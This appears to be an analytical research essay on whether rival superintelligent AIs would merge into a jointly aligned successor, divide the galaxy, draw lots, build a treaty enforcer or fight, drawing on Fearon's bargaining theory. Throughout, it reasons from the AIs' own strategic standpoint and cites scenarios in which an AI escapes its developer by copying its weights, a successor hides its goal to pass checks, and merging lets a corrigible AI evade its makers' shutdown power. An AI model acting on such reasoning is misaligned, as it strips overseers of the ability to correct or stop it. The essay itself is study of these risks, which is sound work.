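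Carlsmith doesn't think this argument settles the matter, because its defenders would have to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so if you accept it, most humans would be disastrous rulers by one another's standards. People would even have to distrust their future selves, whose values might have changed slightly after they read a book or fell in love.

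If tiny errors are fatal, they are also fatal in a successor that A builds alone, and in A itself after a few centuries of learning. If A came to believe that value is fragile, it might raise its estimate of its separate risk from 10% to 50%. It should then accept a joint risk of up to 60% to avoid war, rather than 28%. Fragile value makes the future look worse whatever A does, so it favours fighting only if it makes a compromise much harder to get right than a single goal.

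### One successor or two

Carlsmith suggests that the problem is less about values than about the balance of power. Slight differences in values are frightening because we imagine one agent ruling everything. People mostly live together without finding out what their neighbours would do as dictators, but a merger creates an agent that could rule everything. If A and B each built a successor with an independent 10% risk of going wrong, the chance that both went wrong would be 1%.

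A gets nothing from B's half of the galaxy, however well B's successor turns out. A's own successor has a 10% risk of failure with or without the other one, so A has no reason of its own to give anything up for diversification. Someone who valued both paperclips and thumbtacks would have a reason, because the chance that both successors fail is only 1%.

Separate successors can also expose A to B's mistakes. If B's successor turned to making staples, it would have no reason to respect the border. Suppose this led to a war that cut the value of A's part from 0.6 to 0.48. A peaceful division would then be worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.48), or about 0.529, to A, and the highest joint risk A should accept would rise from 10% to about 12%.

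The parents may also be able to do alignment work together that they could not do apart. Suppose training fails 30% of the time for a compromise goal and 20% of the time for a single parent's goal before auditing, and one parent's audit catches half of all failures. Working alone, A reduces its risk to 10%. If B's audit also catches half of the failures that A's misses, the joint risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%, which is lower than A's risk alone even though the compromise is harder to train. If both audits have the same blind spots, the joint risk is 15%, which would still be acceptable if the alternative were war, but not if it were a peaceful division.

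A and B could in principle share their research and then each build their own successor. So pooling research counts in favour of merging only if they would refuse to share it otherwise. They might well refuse, since helping a rival align its successor would make that rival stronger.

### Risk as a cost of peace

The claim that rational AIs might choose war seems to conflict with a well-known argument from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders would ever fight when both sides could avoid the cost of a war by agreeing on its likely result. In his example, two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than $30. The set of such divisions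 is called the bargaining range.

In the model, both parents would prefer a risk-free merger to war if A's share were between 0.432 and 0.712. Joint risk narrows this range from both ends, because each parent needs a larger share to compensate for the risk. At a risk of 10%, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68, and at 28% only a share of 0.6 remains.

Fearon's proof that a range always exists assumes that the peaceful settlement costs nothing. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, adds "costs of peace" to private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes as reasons fully rational actors might fight. The risk that a successor goes wrong is one such cost, so Culp can coherently claim that perfectly rational AIs would choose war over a merger if the joint risk were high enough.

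But this would give them a reason for war only if every other form of peace were just as bad for them. If a better one exists, there is again a bargaining range, and war has to be explained by one of Fearon's two main causes, private information or the inability to commit. Fearon gives less weight to indivisible stakes, since states can usually add payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that the bargaining range isn't empty even when the stakes are indivisible, and that the real difficulty is commitment.

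### Attitudes to risk

Fearon also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. Even cautious parents may have reason to accept an experimental successor, because war is a bigger gamble. With the square-root utilities of the earlier examples, A does better to merge at any joint risk up to about 38%, and B at any up to about 49%. B's limit is higher because war is more likely to leave B with nothing.

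A risk-seeking parent, which Fearon compares to a compulsive gambler, may reject a fixed division of the galaxy even if the successor is flawless. If B's utility is the square of its share, for example, a guaranteed share of 0.4 is worth 0.16 to it, while a war is worth about 0.23. B would still accept a lottery that gave its goals the whole galaxy 40% of the time, because that is worth 0.4.

Culp may be using "dangerous uncertainty" to mean a risk whose odds are hard to estimate, as distinct from ordinary risk. A and B might have a good idea of their odds in a war and very little idea of the joint risk. Suppose A can say only that the joint risk is between 5% and 50%. If it takes the midpoint, 27.5%, it should merge, but only narrowly. If it judges every option by the worst odds it considers plausible, the merger is worth only 0.3 to it. War would be worth 0.36 even if A's chance of winning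 were as low as 0.5, so A fights. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational agent may reason this way, and Culp's conclusion is much easier to defend if it may. The argument also requires A to be surer of its odds in a war between superintelligences than of its ability to build a mind, although no AI will have had much experience of either.

### When the parents disagree about the risk

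The smallest share a parent can accept is its outside option divided by its estimate of the chance that the merger works. Suppose A estimates the joint risk at 15% and B at 35%. A then needs a share of about 0.508 and B needs about 0.443. These add up to 0.951, so they can make a deal. If the estimates are swapped, A needs about 0.665 and B about 0.339, which add up to slightly more than 1, so they can't. A deal is easier to reach when the more worried parent has the weaker outside option.

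Fearon would not expect such a disagreement to last. Following Harsanyi, he holds that rational agents with the same information reach the same probabilities. He also cites Robert Aumann's result that if two agents both know that they are rational, and know each other's estimates, those estimates can't differ. So if A and B still disagree after talking it over, either one of them knows something that the other doesn't, or they have reached the limits of their reasoning. Both are plausible here, because each parent knows much more than its rival about its own training methods, and estimating the risk is extremely hard.

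B also has a motive to sound worried, because a parent that claims to fear the successor can ask for a larger share as compensation. A could test B's sincerity by offering it a choice between a share of 0.44 and a share of 0.4 with extra audits that would catch a quarter of all failures. A share is worthless if the successor fails, so the audits are worth more to B if it believes the risk is high. If B believes the risk is 35%, the audits are the better offer, worth about 0.295 compared with 0.286. If B believes the risk is 10%, the larger share is better, worth 0.396 compared with 0.37.

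Sometimes a parent can't share what it knows even if it wants to. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had much better intelligence, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, a parent that explains exactly how it would detect a rigged successor teaches its rival how to rig one without getting caught.

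### When peace without a merger won't hold

The lower limits in the table apply only if A and B can divide the galaxy and keep to the division. Fearon's account of preventive war shows why they might not manage it. Suppose A is growing quickly and will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war instead of 60%. It can then demand a new border and leave B with only what B could expect from fighting at that point, 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. B does better by attacking today, which gives it an expected 0.288. A would be willing to promise restraint, but nothing would enforce the promise. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later invasion.

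Such shifts in power could be common among AIs that improve fast and unevenly. B's real alternative to merging is then war, so the limit is 28% rather than 10%. A merger avoids the problem by pooling the parents' resources. The case for accepting a risky successor is therefore strongest when power is shifting quickly, although this is also when the parents have the least time to make the successor safe.

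The merger also requires that neither parent attack before the hand-over. Fearon shows that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range, and either parent could strike while the successor is still under construction. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked by surprise, and with probability 0.45 if B did. A surprise attack is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A and 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.396 to B. For both to prefer merging, the merger has to be worth at least 0.936 in total, so the joint risk can't be higher than about 6%. Of all the changes to the model, this one weakens the case for merging the most. Fear of a surprise attack could break up a deal whose alignment risk both parents would otherwise have accepted.

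### If somebody else builds anyway

A common objection to holding back is that cautious agents lose. If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not share their goals, the remaining one builds it, and that successor takes over. The argument also applies more generally, because checking takes time. An agent that doesn't much mind what its successors want can try new designs and copy itself freely while a careful agent is still running tests. Over time, the careless agents should come to control more of the world.

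Some participants in the online debate answer that such careless agents should be rare, because an AI ambitious enough to build a better version of itself would normally want that version to share its goals. Critics object that this assumes an AI with a stable goal about the state of the world. Current AI agents mostly do the task they are given. If you ask one to speed up a program, it doesn't usually consider whether somebody will use the program to train a competitor.

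According to another answer, a sophisticated AI could imitate the careless ones until the competition ends, then use whatever it had gained to pursue its own goals. This would work if its goals survived the period of carelessness. But an AI that could guarantee their survival would already know how to align its successors, and would not need to be careless.

The selection argument has some force as a forecast, since the AIs with the fewest scruples about their successors may well be the ones whose successors end up in control. But it is weak as advice to A, because A wants paperclips and doesn't care about having descendants. If A's successor wins the race and makes staples, A gets no more paperclips than if an unrelated AI's successor had won.

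Reckless competitors do lower the value of A's outside option. Suppose that if A and B fail to merge, there is a 50% chance that a third AI overtakes both of them, and that a merged successor would be strong enough to prevent this. Fighting is then worth only 0.216 to A, and A should accept a joint risk of up to 64%. If building the joint successor takes so long that the third AI has the same 50% chance of overtaking them before it is finished, the limit returns to 28%. Culp's point about the time it takes to verify and align a joint design therefore weakens the case for merging most in a race, where the pressure to merge is greatest.

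Suppose that many pairs of rivals face the same joint risk and each pair estimates it imperfectly. Pairs that underestimate the risk will tend to merge, while those that overestimate it will tend to fight or find another arrangement, so the average merger will be riskier than the parents who agreed to it believed. If A's estimate is just below its limit, A should therefore assume that the true risk is probably somewhat higher.

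## Arrangements that rely less on the successor's goals

Besides a full merger or a war, A and B could divide the galaxy, draw lots for it, build an AI that only keeps the peace between them, or hand over their resources slowly while they can still correct the successor. All of these depend less on training a compromise goal correctly, but each requires A and B to keep a promise that a full merger would make unnecessary.

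| Arrangement | Goal misgeneralization | Value drift | Promise the parents have to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Can ruin both shares | Can ruin both shares | None after the hand-over |
| Division | Only in each side's own successor | Only on each side, unless it leads to war | Not to attack or cross the border |
| Lottery for control | None until the winner builds a successor | Only in the winner | The loser deletes itself |
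| Treaty-enforcing AI | Less likely, because the goal is narrower | Still possible | To keep the peace until the enforcer is strong enough |
| Gradual hand-over | Correctable if it shows in time | Correctable until the parents let go | Not to use their control to reopen the bargain |

### Dividing the galaxy

If A and B draw a border and stay separate, nobody has to train an AI on a compromise, and each decides for itself whether to build a successor. Both sides can still suffer goal misgeneralization and value drift, but if A's successor starts pursuing staples, B keeps its own share unless the failure leads to a war.

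The parents give up the gains from pooling their resources, and they have to police the border over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains that this policing can fail because the neighbours of a conquered galaxy may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. The same delay affects trade. Suppose Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to spend some resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out.

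If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, A and B may not need to fear invasion, but they could still waste a lot of energy racing each other to unclaimed stars. Forethought also mentions that a reckless civilisation might set off a reaction that no border could stop, destroying everything around it at the speed of light. Physicists have not ruled this out.

The further the parents spread, the more likely drift is to cause trouble of this kind. Suppose B settles 1,000 star systems, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of eventually turning into something that attacks its neighbours. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. A's treaty with B would not help much then, because B itself might still be honouring it.

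The border also has to survive changes in power, which can lead a declining parent to attack early, as Fearon explained. The parent may only need to believe that it is declining. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the risk that rival states take extreme preventive action against the United States because they see its AI development as a severe threat, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. The United States could respond by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If A were growing stronger, it would have to demonstrate the same to B, and a promise alone would probably not be enough.

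*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AIs, suggests measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. A cap on both parents would keep the odds of a war stable, but it would slow them down, and each would have to check that the other wasn't secretly exceeding it. The paper also argues that limits on war need focal points, which are similarities between the sides that each expects the other to respect. An AI fighting humans might have no cities or territory for them to spare if it spared theirs. A and B could more easily agree on such a limit, since a division gives each of them a territory.

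Competition itself might cause drift. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes the worry that AIs which copy themselves quickly will compete so hard for resources that only those devoted to expansion survive, whatever goals they started with. Millidge then questions whether competition destroys all other values. If it does, A and B could divide the galaxy fairly and still both end up caring only about holding on to it.

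### Drawing lots for control

As an alternative to a merger, Culp suggests a "probabilistic elimination contract", an idea he credits to Alek Westover. In his example, a war would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of control and DeepCent a 10% chance, with a 50% chance of mutual destruction. Under the contract, a random draw doubles the two AIs' chances to 80% and 20%, and the loser is deleted.

The 80–20 split keeps the ratio between their chances in a war, but they still have to bargain because other splits would also be better for both than fighting. Agent-5 gains from any draw that gives it more than 40%, and DeepCent from any that leaves Agent-5 less than 90%. DeepCent could argue for 65–35, which gives each side a chance 25 percentage points higher than fighting would.

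A lottery between the rivals themselves doesn't require a successor, unlike a lottery over the successor's weights. The winner already exists and has its own goals, so it doesn't need training that could give it the wrong ones. It will still change as it learns, and it may later want to build a successor, but it would face the same risks if it won a war.

The drawback is that one parent gets nothing. With the square-root utilities of the earlier examples, a 60% chance of the whole galaxy is worth 0.6 to A, while a certain 60% of the galaxy is worth about 0.77. A pure paperclip maximiser would value the two equally, but a more cautious parent would prefer the certain share.

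Culp doubts that the AIs could enforce the contract. Each needs proof that the loser has been deleted, but a parent with enough access to delete its rival could do so before the draw. No stronger third party exists to carry out the result. Copies make deletion even harder to prove. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about close competitors, the Chinese developer freezes every running copy of Agent-4 it knows about, but Agent-4 has already sent its parameters to crypto-mining farms and cloud servers around the world.

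Suppose DeepCent would accept losing the draw but suspects that Agent-5 would start a war if it lost, with the original odds. If Agent-5 were certain to do this, DeepCent's chance of ending up in control would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, compared with 10% if it fights now. DeepCent should sign only if it thinks Agent-5 is at least 44% likely to accept a loss. An updateless agent would accept a loss, but DeepCent would need some way to tell that Agent-5 reasons like this.

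### An AI that only keeps the peace

If nobody can enforce a deal between the parents, they could build an enforcer. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project imagines three AIs that reach this kind of deal in December 2027. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States, Agent-4 has escaped from its American developer, and Deep-2 has great influence over China's government. Agent-4 and Deep-2 control enough weapons to do terrible damage, though they would probably lose an all-out war. They agree with Elara-3 to leave Earth alone and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

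The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce this division, along with a public arms-control treaty for AI. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 replaced its parents and pursued their goals for them. Here, the parents survive and pursue their own goals in their own parts of space, so Consensus-1 only has to track who owns what and stop anyone who tries to take more.

The advantage for A and B is that an enforcer doesn't need to understand paperclips or thumbtacks. If it has to decide whether a half-sized thumbtack counts, the contract is flawed. A and B can also test an enforcer on simulated invasions more easily than they could test a successor on every conflict between their goals.

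Even so, a narrow goal can misgeneralize. An enforcer trained only on attacks by fleets might learn to stop all large ship movements, including A's harmless ones, or might overlook an attack that uses no ships. The enforcer must also be stronger than either parent, so neither can stop it if its goal goes badly wrong. The AIs in the scenario are only fairly certain that they have built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals.

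In the earlier model, a peaceful division is worth 0.54 to A if A then builds its own successor, and war is worth 0.432, so A should accept up to a 20% chance that the enforcer ruins everything. But A should prefer the enforcer to a merger with a joint risk of 20% only if the enforcer's risk is below about 11%, because A would also face the 10% risk in its own successor.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar system for human governments. The major powers would first agree on a written description of the AI's duties, such as preventing invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. They would then inspect its training to make sure the AI follows this description and has no backdoor. The AI would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless the major powers agreed by consensus, through a procedure fixed in advance. But the proposal assumes that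 people have basically solved alignment, so it helps more with distrust between rivals than with misgeneralization. The AI would also keep improving itself so that it could safely allow others to build stronger AIs, so its values could drift.

If the powers could not agree on a single system, the post suggests that an American system and a Chinese system oversee each other. It does not specify how the two systems would settle a disagreement. With two enforcers, A and B would be close to where they began, as armed rivals with no higher authority.

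An enforcer also changes later negotiations. One reader of the post noted that war is the last resort in today's disputes, so if an AI bans it, a lot depends on what replaces it. Suppose A and B put off dividing some distant galaxies, and their enforcer blocks all claims until they agree. B can then hold out for half of them, although it would have expected less from a war. If A foresees this, it will want to settle the division before it agrees to build the enforcer.

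An enforcer at the centre of a galaxy can't respond quickly at its edge, so Forethought considers putting a copy on every probe that leaves the solar system. Each copy would hold decisive power over the colony it travels with, and would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy too. It could also monitor contracts such as the one between Earl and Andy. Identical copies would share any flaw. Using different designs would avoid that, but with ten designs that each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 9.6%, and one rogue colony might be enough for a disaster. The copies could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, which would limit how long they had to stay reliable. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow set of rules.

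The parent AIs also have to keep their deal until the successor is ready to enforce it. In AI Futures Project's scenario, it takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to return to their plan for a takeover. The deal holds, but the scenario's author writes that it could plausibly have collapsed, and chose this version largely because it was easier to model. In a comment on the story, Kokotajlo said the upheaval and treaty happened a bit too fast and too optimistically. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and ran into problems, which is at most weak evidence that rivals would need something like it.

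### Handing over slowly

A and B could still build a full successor but transfer their resources in stages, keeping enough to stop or correct it. This is the only arrangement in the table that could repair both goal misgeneralization and value drift. If the successor starts making staples with the first tenth of the steel, A and B can retrain it. They can also correct it if it drifts a century later, provided they still have control.

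Suppose 30% of successors built this way have a serious fault, and two thirds of the faults show before the parents give up control. Of every 100 successors, the parents catch 20 faulty ones and let through 70 sound ones and 10 faulty ones. A successor that passes then has a 10 in 80, or 12.5%, chance of being faulty, well under the 28% risk that A would accept to avoid war.

A successor that hid its real goal would pass this test. Also, nobody can correct the successor in the last stage, unlike in the earlier ones. An agent that protects its goals resists correction, so A and B would have to train the successor to accept correction, and that trait could misgeneralize like any other.

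More seriously, the parents can also use their control against each other. If either parent can rewrite the successor alone, B can raise the weight the successor gives to B's goal. If both have to agree, they will agree to stop the successor making staples, but A will refuse to correct a fault that favours paperclips.

A compromise between these rules would let either parent restore a sealed copy of the original successor, but both would have to agree to any change in its goals. B could then undo drift without A's permission and without gaining anything beyond the contract. But restoring the original would not help if it had learned the wrong goal in training. Fixing that would require rewriting its goals, and the parents would have to reopen the contract or at least argue about what it meant.

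A parent with even a simple power to stop a faulty successor can also threaten to stop a sound one to get better terms. Suppose stopping the successor sends both parents back to the original choice between a deal and a war. B's share in a sound successor is worth 0.4, while war is worth 0.288 to B, so B's threat is not credible at first. It becomes credible if B's chance of winning a war rises from 40% to more than about 56%, perhaps because B learned A's methods while they worked together. A's threat becomes credible if A's chance of winning rises above about 83%.

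The parents could reduce this danger by making themselves dependent on each other during the transfer. In AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI form a looser partnership before the treaty, mixing hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company's operations. Both keep cooperating because neither can seize power alone. If that changes, for example because B becomes able to run A's factories without A's help, B loses this reason to keep its word.

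### When one parent answers to humans

Correction is harder to arrange if the parents already answer to different people, or if only one of them answers to anyone. An AI is corrigible if it lets humans shut down or change it and its successors. Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that is not corrigible, and the same argument applies to two AIs that are corrigible in different ways.

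Suppose A's human makers can shut it down and B answers to nobody. If A's makers can also shut down the successor, they can switch off the part of it that serves B, so B will refuse to merge. If they can't, A has escaped their control by merging, which a corrigible AI would not do. If B instead answers to other humans, the parents could require both groups to approve a shutdown. Neither group could then stop the successor on its own, and each would have to decide whether peace was worth losing that power.

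Dai concluded that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. A treaty may partly do that. Elara-3 reports its negotiations to the White House, which accepts the deal, and it can go on answering to the United States within its own quarter of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't have to become corrigible. But the Americans have to give up control of Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty, because the other two AIs would never have agreed to let them keep a private off switch for it.

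### Law and trade instead of merging

Matthew Barnett, who debated these questions with Dai online, doubts that separate agents need to merge to live in peace. Agents with different values and unequal power commonly develop laws, trade and ways to compromise, because even the powerful usually lose less that way than by fighting. He expects AIs to have a similar interest in secure property, because an AI that is good at earning money can get rich without stealing, and newer AIs will one day make it obsolete too. Barnett compares this to how institutions don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80, because younger people would wonder whether they were next.

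He also expects AIs' ability to merge to grow gradually. Present AIs can't do it, and he thinks humans will hand over control while AIs coordinate only modestly better than people. If power started to concentrate in merged agents, people would see it happening and could pull back.

Dai replied that developers already merge models by combining their parameters, and that they could also train a new model with the combined computing power, data and algorithms of two others. Barnett answered that by merging he meant forming one agent that pursues both sets of values, and he doubted that the existing technique reliably does that. Dai then asked why the limits of present AIs should be much evidence of how easily future ones will merge. A related argument from the wider debate is that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has, that some of these are bound to coordinate far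 better than humans, and that competition will favour them.

Barnett seems right about the existing technique, since averaging two networks' parameters doesn't specify how the result should weigh one set of goals against the other. Dai is right that this is weak evidence about the long run. The risk of misgeneralization strengthens Barnett's case for the period in between, because AIs may learn to build joint successors well before they can align them. Until they can do both, they would have a reason to use laws, and Dai's argument leaves that reason out.

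Whether laws would be enough depends partly on how many agents there are. If A attacks B in a world of ten equally strong AIs, the other eight can side with B and outnumber A nine to one. If A and B are alone, nobody can enforce a judgment against either of them, which is the problem Culp found with his lottery. Barnett's critics add that an AI could obey the law only until it was strong enough to get away with breaking it, or that a group of AIs could agree to rob the others and share the proceeds.

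Salib makes a legal case for something like Barnett's view in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He argues that giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk that they try to take over. His proposal concerns AIs and humans, but A and B could use the same rights against each other if they lived among others strong enough to enforce a court's decisions. A parent that expected to outgrow all the others would have less reason to respect the court, and its neighbours would have more reason to act before it outgrew them.
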